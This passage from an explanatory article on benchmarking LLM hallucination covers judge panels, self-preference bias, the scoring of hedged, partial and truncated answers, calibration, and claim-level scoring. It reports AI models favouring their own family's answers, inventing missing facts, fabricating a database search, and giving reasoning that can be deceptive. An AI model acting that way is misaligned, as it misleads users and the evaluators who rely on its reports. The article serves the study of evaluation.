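where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel labelled 72.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, but 29 of those labels were wrong.

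*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that choose the better of two responses. Ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family or prompt style didn't remove their shared errors.

Neither of these tasks is the same as grading a factual answer against a reference, and judges might share fewer errors when they can see the right answer. The closest test is probably in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, where three judges graded the 200 medical answers. They deviated from the human annotator in different directions, which is when a majority vote ought to help most. Even so, the study couldn't show that the vote was more accurate than the original judge.

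Human labels may be a better use of money than extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used five human-labelled datasets to model each judge's bias and correct for it. This correction reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

A second judge is still useful for finding responses that people should read, and *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* recommends using two judges this way. People would also need to read some of the responses on which the judges agree, to catch errors that both judges make.

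### Do judges favour their own family?

The judge and the tested model often come from the same company, so a judge that favors its own family's style could distort a ranking. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from open-ended tasks without a reference answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare pairs of responses, and no judge compared responses it had written itself. A family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges.

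A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure, because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's responses because they are better. Comparing one judge's ratings of different families made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not biased at all. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' ratings of the same family, both showed a bias of 7.6 points. Familiarity may explain part of this bias, since judges tended to support text that was easier for them to predict.

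In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

For questions with known answers, the evidence that judges favour their own answers is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on mathematics, code and factual multiple-choice questions, so it could separate justified preference from harmful preference, in which the judge favours its own wrong answer. Harmful preference persisted mainly on questions the judge itself did badly on, and long reasoning before the verdict reduced it. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which covers questions answered from a given text, found little or no self-preference.

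Together these results suggest that the problem should be smaller when the judge sees a reference answer, because it can check the answer against the reference instead of relying on its own knowledge. Without a reference, the problem would be bad on hard factual benchmarks, because judges are likely to get those questions wrong too. Any remaining favouritism would mostly lead the judge to mark incorrect answers as correct, which would lower the hallucination rate and raise accuracy. Neither α nor β covers this error.

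*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) checks whether judges favour their own provider's models, using a simple method that other benchmarks could copy. Three judges from different providers grade every short answer, and a judge counts as lenient when it marks an answer correct that the other two mark incorrect. Each judge's leniency towards its own provider's models is then compared with its leniency towards other providers' models.

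AA-Omniscience used a Gemini judge at launch and now uses one from OpenAI. A judge's bias towards its own developer's models could have helped Google's models at launch and could help OpenAI's now, but it can't explain why a Google model leads version 1.1.

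## How are hedged and partial answers scored?

One of the seven worked examples in AA-Omniscience's judge prompt is a hedged answer to the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. The model answers that it isn't aware of who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues label this "not attempted" because the model admits that it doesn't know, "even though it has other information on the topic".

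Other rules would give the same response a different label. It would be correct under a rule that only required the right person to be named somewhere in the response. SimpleQA's rule also scores a named answer despite a hedge, but a response is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is incorrect.

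By analogy, the barns response is incorrect because it names Goldman. The analogy is inexact, though, because "Goldman or Ginet" is true if the answer is Ginet. A judge that applied the definitions literally might find no contradiction and grade the response "not attempted".

A third rule comes from *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to cut a model's reasoning short when a question has no answer. Its judge prompt, adapted from AbstentionBench's yes-or-no prompt, counts admissions of ignorance, high uncertainty and stated assumptions as abstention. A response is not an abstention if it answers the question as written "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty". The barns response is therefore an abstention here too, but the two prompts classify a response differently when it expresses doubt without admitting ignorance.

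The table applies the three rules to the barns response and to three invented ones. The labels are inferences from the rules, except for the first one in the AA-Omniscience column.

| Response | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA | Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know, but it could have been Goldman or Ginet." | Not attempted | Probably incorrect | Abstention |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it was Ginet." | Correct | Correct | Probably abstention |
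| "I'm very unsure, but my guess is Goldman." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Abstention |
| "Assuming you mean the barn façade case, it was Goldman." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Probably abstention |

The broad definition makes more sense for the questions that Xie and colleagues ask. One of them is "How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market?", without the sentences that say how many eggs the woman's ducks lay and what she charges for them. A response that states an assumption of 16 eggs a day shows the user what information is missing. On a question with a known answer, the same definition would excuse a wrong guess. The last two responses in the table would lower the hallucination rate even though both give the wrong name.

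The definition can also cause right answers to be counted as abstentions. Xie and colleagues cut the background from science questions to make them unanswerable, but when they had GPT-5.4 Pro check 50 of them, it rated 7 as still answerable. If a model stated an assumption and then answered one of those 7 correctly, the judge could label the response an abstention.

### Denying that an answer exists

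Some responses contain neither an answer nor a plain admission of ignorance. *SimpleQA Verified* gives examples of responses that SimpleQA's original judge often graded inconsistently. One question asks how many years the character Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*, and the reference answer is 7. The model responded that the show doesn't explicitly give the number, though Burt had clearly been there for a very long time.

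"Incorrect" seems the better label for that response, though "not attempted" looks reasonable because the response gives no number. If the reference answer is right, the claim that the show never gives the number is false, and a user who believes it will stop looking.

Another example is harder to score. A model was asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, and responded that it couldn't find him in the major databases it had access to. This response doesn't deny that he exists. However, the benchmark's questions are meant for models without search tools, and if this model had none, it made up the database search. A judge that compares the response only with the reference answer has no basis for penalising that fabrication.

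### How much detail is enough?

A partial answer, in AA-Omniscience's prompt, is one that is "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail". The boundary is easiest to see with numbers. Jackson and colleagues give these four examples:

| Reference answer | Response | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24.8 | 25 | Partial | Not the right level of detail |
| 28 (in millions of dollars) | 28.1 million | Partial | More detail than the question requires |
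| 1.5.0 (a software version) | 1.5 | Incorrect | Incomplete version number |
| 100 million | 100.2 million | Correct | Correct to the last significant figure |

No single rule explains all four. The version number is a deliberate exception, since the prompt requires identifiers to match exactly. This makes sense because the question asked for three numbers and "1.5" could refer to a whole series of releases.

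The answer 28.1 million is graded partial and 100.2 million is graded correct, although each is slightly more precise than its reference answer and equals it after rounding. Both should be partial if extra detail makes an answer partial, or correct if agreement after rounding is enough.

A percentage tolerance doesn't fit all the labels either. The response 100.2 is 0.2% off, 28.1 is 0.4% off and 25 is 0.8% off, so a cut-off at 0.3% would fit these three labels. But the prompt also accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m, which is 1.2% off.

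Extra detail in a non-numeric answer is not penalized. In another of the prompt's examples, the reference answer is the acronym "NAS", and a response that also spells it out is graded correct.

A workable rule for quantities would be to round the response to the precision of the reference answer and count it as correct if the two match. If they don't match but the reference answer rounds to the response, as 24.8 rounds to 25, the response is partial. Any other response is incorrect. This rule fits every example in the table except 28.1 million.

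The judge's prompt doesn't include all four of these examples. The "25" example appears in the paper's description of the labels but not in the prompt. The prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, which "25" fails, but it doesn't specify whether such a failure makes the answer partial or incorrect.

#### Benchmarks without a label for partial answers

Under SimpleQA's definitions, an incomplete response that doesn't contradict the reference answer is "not attempted". Wei and colleagues don't seem to have applied this consistently. In their check with a third annotator, they counted seven incomplete answers as incorrect, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year. Giving only the year doesn't contradict the reference answer, so those answers should have been "not attempted", unless this check counted any answer that wasn't fully correct as incorrect.

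*SimpleQA Verified* removes much of the guesswork from grading numerical answers by storing an acceptable range with the reference answer. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the reference answer is 33.7738, with a range of 33.7586 to 33.8022. The old rule about the last significant figure would have required the model to place the city within about 11 metres. The new range is almost 5 kilometres wide, which is more reasonable for a city.

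Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4% when the developers rewrote the numerical reference answers as ranges. Part of that increase could be variation between runs, but 1.9 points is a lot for a change that affects only questions with numerical answers and doesn't alter the model.

Someone still has to decide how wide a range should be. One model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour by 1913, while the reference answer is 200. That is close enough for a conversation about her career but might not be for a biography. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about the severity of errors in general, noting that an overestimate on a capacity sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study.

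### What partial answers do to the rate

Suppose a run of 100 questions produces 50 correct answers, 20 incorrect answers, 10 partial answers and 20 abstentions. The table shows the results if the benchmark counts partial answers separately or adds them to one of the other counts.

| | Kept apart | Counted as incorrect | Counted as correct | Counted as not attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
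| Rate over all questions | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Rate over attempts | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 28.6% |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Net score | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Reclassifying partial answers as either incorrect or correct raises the rate over non-correct responses, but reclassifying them as abstentions does not. Counting them as incorrect adds 10 to the numerator, for a rate of 30/50. Counting them as correct removes 10 from the denominator, for a rate of 20/40. A judge that marks more partial answers correct therefore raises the model's measured hallucination rate, even though the model's accuracy and net score improve.

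How a benchmark scores even a small share of partial answers can change the measured hallucination rate by several percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 had a published rate of 72.6% on AA-Omniscience's original questions, with only about 2.4% of its responses partial. Counting these as correct would have raised the rate to about 78%, and counting them as incorrect would have raised it to about 80%.

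The effect is large because Fable 5.1 got about two thirds of the questions right, so 2.4% of all responses is more than 7% of the responses that weren't correct. On this measure, how partial answers are scored matters more as models get more accurate.

### Degrees of claimed knowledge

Partial credit can also apply when there is no true answer to approach. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented bacteria. They made the names in four ways, with 50 names each:

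- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli".

The models only had to label their own knowledge of the bacteria as "limited" (only basic facts or context), "intermediate" (several specific details) or "extensive" (in-depth, reference-level information). Two of the three prompts also offered "NA", for no information.

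Hallucination rates range from roughly 0% to 65% across models if only intermediate and extensive claims count as hallucinations. If limited claims are added as partial hallucinations, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%, though the model with the highest rate may not be the same in both cases.

The form of the question may account for some of this. In the prompt without "NA", a model that follows the instructions has to claim at least limited knowledge of a species that doesn't exist. Münch and colleagues don't break the ranges down by prompt. A model that always chose a label could not score as low as the 0.5% minimum on the prompt without "NA", so either the best models refused to choose one or the ranges leave that prompt out.

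It's also debatable whether a limited claim is false. *Escherichia* is a real and well-studied genus, so a model could truthfully claim to have some context for "Escherichia phantasmus". The same claim about "Corpus magnum" is harder to defend. Separate results for the four kinds of name would show whether models make this distinction.

Bang and colleagues avoid the problem in HalluLens by expecting a refusal for every invented name. Their test also differs because the model writes a free response, which can contain an invented habitat or discoverer. A model that calls its knowledge "limited" hasn't yet fabricated any facts about the bacterium. If a user asked for some, it might fabricate them or admit that it has none.

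Münch and colleagues also combine the labels into a score. A response gets 3 points for a refusal or "NA", 2 for limited, 1 for intermediate and 0 for extensive, and the score is the average. This uses more information than a yes-or-no rate, but the equal steps between labels are a choice. A model that claims limited knowledge of every invented species scores 2, and so does a model that answers "NA" for two thirds of them and claims extensive knowledge of the rest. A microbiologist would surely prefer the first model, because the second claims extensive knowledge of about 67 bacteria that don't exist.

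A separate test on thousands of real species detects models that choose the same cautious label every time. It measures how closely a model's claimed knowledge of each species follows the number of Google results for that species. A model that always chose "limited" would show no relationship. But the number of results is only a stand-in for what a model can correctly state, and neither test checks whether the model's facts are correct.

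### Should expressed doubt earn credit?

If Goldman is the wrong name, SimpleQA labels both "It was Goldman" and "I would guess Goldman, but check" incorrect, although the second is more useful because it warns the reader that the name may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues object that scoring answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for appropriately expressing uncertainty or leaving out a dubious detail. Their own experiments add a label for abstention, but this doesn't solve the problem for hedged guesses. They acknowledge that their three labels are "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

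Such an evaluation would measure linguistic calibration, which is how closely a model's expressions of doubt match how often it is wrong. The answers a well-calibrated model introduces with "I'm fairly sure" are right more often than those it introduces with "I would guess".

Models have at least some of the information needed for this. Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to give their best guess on SimpleQA questions and a percentage confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but all the models were overconfident. Larger models were better calibrated: GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview did better than o1-mini.

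The second method was to ask each question 100 times and record how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, this frequency was roughly equal to the share of those answers that were right. The models are from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful because a model can't improve its result by adding caveats.

#### Scoring a percentage

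A stated percentage is easier to score than a phrase. One standard method is the Brier score, long used for weather forecasts. If *q* is the stated confidence and *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for that answer is (*q* − *x*)², and lower is better. An answer with a true chance *r* of being right has an expected score of

*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*²

This is lowest when *q* = *r*, so on average a model loses by exaggerating its confidence and also by understating it.

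Three hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 40 right. The first gives a confidence of 100% with every answer. The second gives 40% with every answer. The third gives 70% with half of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 10% with the other half, of which 5 are right.

| | Always certain | Always 40% sure | Doubt varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate over all questions, ignoring confidence | 60% | 60% | 60% |
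| Same rate, if answers below 50% confidence count as abstentions | 60% | 0% | 15% |
| Correct answers left under that rule | 40 | 0 | 35 |
| Average Brier score | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

If hedged answers are excused, the second model gets a hallucination rate of 0% because it hedges everything, even though its caveats don't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. It is also perfectly calibrated, since exactly 40% of its answers are right, so calibration alone isn't a sufficient test. The Brier score ranks the third model first because that model's doubt falls mostly on its wrong answers.

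Percentages also let people with different needs use the same results. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer is worth using only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues use to set scoring rules. The third model's 70% answers are good enough for someone with *L* = 1, whose threshold is 50%, but not for someone with *L* = 3, whose threshold is 75%.

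A model's percentages may be inconsistent with each other. For example, it might give a bird species a higher probability than the family it belongs to. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) reports a small test that found inconsistencies in some models' guesses, separately from how far the guesses were from the truth. The author calls the test somewhat underpowered, so it is at most a reason to check for consistency in larger ones.

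A more serious limitation is that people rarely ask for percentages. A model might give sensible percentages when asked and still write "It was Goldman" without hedging in ordinary conversation. To score ordinary responses, a judge has to convert words into degrees of confidence, and it isn't clear whether "probably" means 60% or 85%. Errors in that conversion would add to the judge's other errors.

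#### When the caveat gets lost

Giving credit for a caveat also assumes that the user sees it and acts on it. Someone in a hurry may copy the answer and skip the caveat, and a program that extracts only the answer for a database will drop the caveat. In both cases, a hedged error does the same harm as a confident one. This supports SimpleQA's strict rule for systems whose output goes straight into other software. For people reading a chat window, the strength of the argument depends on how often they ignore caveats, which no benchmark of model responses can measure.

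Benchmark developers could avoid choosing between the two rules by recording hedging separately from correctness. In the earlier run with 45 correct and 30 incorrect answers, suppose 12 of the incorrect answers were hedged. The rate over all questions is then 30% if every false answer counts, and 18% under the definition by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, which excludes hedged ones.

Hedges on correct answers need to be counted too. If 18 of the 45 correct answers were hedged, the model hedged 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A reader would learn nothing from its caveats, but the model would still get credit for them in the 18% rate. If it had hedged only 3 of the correct answers, a caveat would be a strong warning, since 12 of the 15 hedged answers would be wrong.

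## What happens when a reasoning model never reaches an answer?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. For the question about coal coke, it might generate several thousand tokens of estimates and revisions before it gives the number. If generation stops before then, the benchmark gets an empty or cut-off response and still has to label it.

### Where the tokens go

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, calls this working "reasoning tokens" and distinguishes them from input and output tokens. According to Together AI's *Reasoning*, the company's servers return the reasoning in one field and the final answer in another. A benchmark program that reads only the answer field will find it empty if the model was still reasoning when generation stopped.

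The most common reason a model never reaches an answer is probably a token limit. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on legal documents, the reasoning and the answer shared a limit of 32,768 tokens, with none reserved for the answer. Some responses used all of them on reasoning. A model can also repeat itself until it reaches the limit or the request times out.

Sometimes the call to the server fails and no response arrives. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* separates these failures from cases where the model used up its allowance, because a dropped connection is no evidence about the model. The cause of one failed request to a Gemini model was unclear, though, because the error record didn't show whether the connection broke or the program failed to decode the response.

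A response that reaches the token limit may still contain an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the truncation rate as the share of responses that stop because they reach this limit. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model it tested had a truncation rate of 59.2%. It finished only 40.8% of its responses, but 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least 10% of all responses were cut off and still contained the right answer. The truncation rate is therefore only a rough guide to how many answers are missing.

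### How blank responses affect the rate

On AA-Omniscience, a blank response that reaches the judge counts as "not attempted", so it lowers the published hallucination rate just as "I don't know" would. For AbstentionBench's mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues instead instruct the judge that checks answers to mark an empty response incorrect.

Suppose a run of 100 questions produces 40 correct answers, 30 incorrect answers, 10 abstentions and 20 unfinished answers. The table shows three ways to score the unfinished ones.

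| | Counted as abstentions | Excluded | Counted as incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Rate over all questions | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Rate over attempts | 42.9% | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 50% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Net score | 10 | 12.5 | −10 |

If the model had finished all 20 answers, the rate over non-correct responses would still have been at least 50% and at most 83.3%, however many of the 20 were correct, incorrect or abstentions.

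The width of the range is the number of unfinished answers divided by the number of non-correct responses, here 20/60. The same share of unfinished answers therefore produces a wider range for a more accurate model. If a model with 68% accuracy, such as Claude Fable 5.1, left 2% of questions unfinished, the range would be about 6 percentage points wide (2/32).

Excluding the unfinished answers gives the right rate if those 20 questions would have turned out like the other 80. That is doubtful, because models probably run out of tokens more often on hard questions. Exclusion also raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, although the model has answered no more questions correctly.

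### How common are unfinished answers?

It isn't clear how many blank responses reach AA-Omniscience's judge. Jackson and colleagues don't give a token limit, a retry rule or a count of empty responses in their paper. Under Artificial Analysis's current methodology, reasoning models get the maximum output their developers allow, and other models get up to 16,384 tokens. The program retries a failed call up to 30 times, and someone reviews any question that still fails. The company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures.

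These general settings don't include a rule for answers cut off at the token limit. Such answers are probably rare when the limit is so large and the question only asks for a name or a number, but a model stuck in a loop can reach any limit.

The company also says that every service offering a proprietary model may block a given question. It says these errors "may lower scores", though not materially. If a blocked question counted as a blank response, it would lower the model's hallucination rate.

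On other tasks, the share of truncated responses varies widely even with the same token limit. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a 32,768-token limit. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, every model had a truncation rate below 1%. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the rate was 6.8% to 11.4% for the four reasoning models and 0.3% to 6.8% for the other four. A developer who checked only MATH-500 might wrongly conclude that the limit was high enough for any mathematics test.

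Judge models can run out of tokens too. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a reasoning model used as a judge produced 24,000 tokens on a single query without any visible output. A judge that didn't use reasoning completed all 2,354 calls, with a truncation rate below 1%.

#### An audit with mostly missing answers

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models who invented the radio, the telephone and other things for which more than one country claims credit. They sent each model 1,380 prompts in 12 languages, five times each. Their standard limit was 1,500 output tokens.

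Two reasoning models often used up their allowance before they answered. GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%. Each model was due to give 6,900 responses, so about 5,300 of GLM-5.1's would have been empty or cut off.

Guey and colleagues turned off reasoning for both models, raised MiniMax's limit to 3,000 tokens and generated the answers again. The completion rates rose to about 95% and 99%. Few answers were then missing, but the results describe the models without reasoning, and someone who uses the default settings might get different answers.

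A benchmark with the audit's settings could have produced a very misleading hallucination rate, though the audit itself didn't measure hallucination. Suppose GLM-5.1 completed 23% of its answers and got half of those right. If blank responses counted as abstentions, 11.5% of all responses would be incorrect and 88.5% would be non-correct. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a hallucination rate of 13%. If the blanks were excluded, the rate would be 100%, because every remaining non-correct response would be incorrect.

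### Cognitive fixation

Unfinished answers are a particular problem when a question has no answer, because the model can keep looking for one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unsolvable mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary fact. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem was unsolvable, and limited each response to 10,000 tokens.

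Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into three types:

- Correct abstention: the model identifies the problem as unanswerable and declines to solve it.
- Hallucinated answer: the model assumes or invents the missing information. In one problem about the price of an appliance, a model added a handling charge of $9.99 that the problem never mentioned.
- Cognitive fixation: the model doesn't reach a conclusion within the limit, often because it keeps rewording the problem or trying methods that can't work.

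In one example of fixation, a problem uses the symbol ⊗ for an operation but never defines it. The model wrote that the problem might not give enough information, then started again with a new guess about what the symbol meant.

The table gives the share of unanswerable problems on which each model abstained, and the average length of its responses. The last column shows the abstention rate with Liu and colleagues' method, which monitors the model's internal activity and prompts it to abstain when the problem looks unanswerable.

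| Model | Abstained | Tokens, unanswerable problems | Tokens, answerable problems | Abstained, with the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 5,088 | 3,446 | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 4,878 | 3,169 | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 3,820 | 2,671 | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 4,411 | 4,245 | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 3,713 | 3,768 | 78% |

Hallucinated answers and fixation together make up the rest, from 46% of responses for Qwen3-14B to 83% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The paper charts the split between them, and both failures tend to be less common in larger models. The three R1-Distill models wrote about 45% to 55% more on unanswerable problems than on answerable ones, while the two Qwen3 models wrote about the same amount on both.

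If a benchmark counted blank responses as abstentions, a model that fixated on an undefined symbol for 10,000 tokens and never answered would get the same credit as one that pointed out the missing definition.

Some evidence suggests that the fixated models could have abstained. Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning wherever the word "wait" appeared and prompted the model for an answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model could then abstain correctly. However, a long response contains many interruptions and therefore many chances to output "I don't know". Liu and colleagues also prompted the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often right, but that prompt reveals that the problem has no answer.

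The models' internal activity provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on it to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, and by the end of the reasoning the classifier was usually right more than 80% of the time. Their method also raised abstention while changing accuracy on ordinary problems by no more than 2.5 points. These models thus seem to contain information about whether a problem can be solved, even when it doesn't affect the final response.

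### Does reasoning make models abstain less?

Kirichenko and colleagues avoided most unfinished answers on AbstentionBench by cutting off the reasoning. They gave two reasoning models 4,000 tokens to reason, then inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and allowed another 4,000 tokens for the answer. Each model was made by training an ordinary model further, so the effect of the extra training is fairly easy to isolate.

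| Model | Type | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Reasoning | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning | 80% | 43% |

Both reasoning models are more accurate than their ordinary versions, but they abstain on far fewer of the unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which matches the average of the two differences in percentage points (20 and 28). As a proportion of the original recall, the drop is about 35%.

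The drop does not seem to come from cutting the models off before they could identify the problem with a question. If it did, recall should have risen when they were allowed to reason for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, but its recall stayed level on one set of word problems and fell on another.

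OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern in recall as its reasoning effort setting was raised. On science questions, recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of mathematics questions, it hardly changed.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers during training biases models towards giving definite answers. They compared the small and large Tülu 3 models before and after such training, and average recall fell from 53% to 51% for the small model and from 67% to 66% for the large one. These drops fit their explanation but are far smaller than those in the table, so other parts of the reasoning training probably matter too. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

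#### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

The AbstentionBench judge normally sees only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave it the reasoning, recall rose and precision fell.

A model asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg might note in its reasoning that the question doesn't give the dog's weight, assume 20 kg, and answer "100 mg". A judge that sees only the answer will find no abstention, but a judge that also sees the reasoning may count the remark about the weight as one. Showing the judge the reasoning raises recall on unanswerable questions, but it lowers precision because passing doubts about answerable questions can also count as abstentions. Precision fell most for models such as s1.1, which writes "Wait" and criticises its own work at length.

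If the score is meant to reflect what users see, the judge should see only the final answer. The dog's owner would read "100 mg" and might never see the doubt in the reasoning. The reasoning is more useful to developers who want to know why the model failed to abstain, although Kirichenko and colleagues caution that it can be deceptive.

Including the reasoning would also distort the scores of unfinished responses. A fixated response contains plenty of doubt and no answer, so the judge could easily label it an abstention.

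### Label, extend, force or rerun

The simplest remedy is to label unfinished answers separately. The program can do this without a judge, because most services report why generation stopped. With a separate count, readers could work out all three rates in the earlier example.

*Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, scores unfinished responses as unanswered and reports how common they are. If more than 15% of a model's responses in one setting are unfinished, the benchmark leaves that result out of the ranking. If the final message is empty but the reasoning field contains a complete reply in the right format, the benchmark scores that reply.

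A 15% threshold would be too lenient for a hallucination rate. If 15 of the 60 non-correct responses in the earlier example were unfinished, the rate could still vary by 25 percentage points.

When a surprisingly low score comes with substantial truncation, *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises evaluators to raise the token limit and repeat the test. In its experiment, doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens cut the truncation rate from 59.2% to 3.0% and raised accuracy from 51.55% to 92.04%. Doubling it again added only 1.14 points. If truncation is already near zero, evaluators should look for another cause of the low score, such as the prompt or the program that extracts the answers.

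Truncation can make a score on a hallucination benchmark look surprisingly good, so evaluators should also check for it when the hallucination rate is low.

Raising the token limit doesn't always eliminate truncation. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, two increases cut truncation from 80% to 50% and then 31%, and the paper suggests that truncation depends at least as much on the difficulty of the problem as on the limit. Results obtained with a larger limit may also overstate how well the model performs for anyone who uses it with a smaller one. *CleanScore* (2026) sensibly reports results from a raised limit beside the original ones. It did this after an increase from 320 to 768 tokens cut truncation from 29.8% to zero for one model and from 40.7% to zero for another.

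Forcing a final answer, as AbstentionBench does, measures what the model outputs when interrupted. This can turn a blank response into a fabrication that no user would have received, or into an abstention like those Liu and colleagues obtained. The method also requires control over the text the model is generating, which is easier with open models. Even then it can fail, as it did on some datasets when DeepSeek R1 Distill kept reasoning after the marker meant to force an answer.

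A forced answer may also be independent of the preceding reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tests for this by having models answer from the question alone, then checking whether part of the reasoning helps them correct a wrong answer.

Rerunning a question is clearly right when a network fault made the call fail, but it is harder to justify when the model ran out of tokens. If a model leaves 20% of its answers unfinished and the program allows three independent tries, only 0.8% of questions will end without an answer, although a user who asks once faces a 20% risk. The company that hosts the model can also cause frequent truncation. According to *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the developers of the MathArena benchmark consider changing the provider and rerunning the model in such cases.

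Some evaluators instead count unfinished answers as incorrect. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* cites earlier work that did this for any response without a complete answer after 32,768 tokens. The argument is that the user waited, and perhaps paid for thousands of tokens, without getting an answer, while "I don't know" would have let them look elsewhere straight away.

That is a good reason to count an unfinished answer against the model's accuracy, but not to count it as a hallucination, since the user hasn't read anything false. In the earlier example, a benchmark could report 40% accuracy, false answers on 30% of all questions and unfinished answers on 20%. If it also published the rate over non-correct responses, it could give 75%, with a note that this excludes unfinished answers.

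## How is abstention counted in long answers and summaries?

Benchmarks for long answers usually score each claim separately. The judge model first splits the text into claims that can be true or false on their own. "Born in Lyon in 1871, she wrote two operas" contains three claims, one each about the place, the year and the operas. The judge then checks each claim against an encyclopedia, web search results or, for a summary, the original document. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that the evidence doesn't support.

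Suppose a model could include twelve claims in the composer's biography, and the three with the lowest confidence are false. Its rate of false claims is 25% if it includes all twelve and 0% if it omits those three. This partial abstention isn't labelled as such, and the reader doesn't learn that anything is missing.

A careful human biographer might well do the same, so the 0% is reasonable. But a model that wrote only "She was a composer" would also get 0%. To distinguish the two, a benchmark needs some estimate of how much the text should contain.

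### FActScore and LongFact

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an early claim-level method, checked the claims in biographies against Wikipedia. A model's score is the average share of supported claims per biography, counting only the biographies it wrote. *FActScore* reports the response rate, the share of requests the model answered, as a separate figure. A model can therefore raise its score by declining to write about obscure people, but its response rate will fall. Facts that it leaves out of a finished biography affect neither figure.

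Averaging over texts also gives a short text as much weight as a long one. If one biography has 4 false claims out of 40 and another has 3 out of 5, the average false share is 35%. Pooling the claims gives 7 out of 45, or 16%. The average suits someone who will read one biography, while the pooled figure suits someone who will copy single facts into a database.

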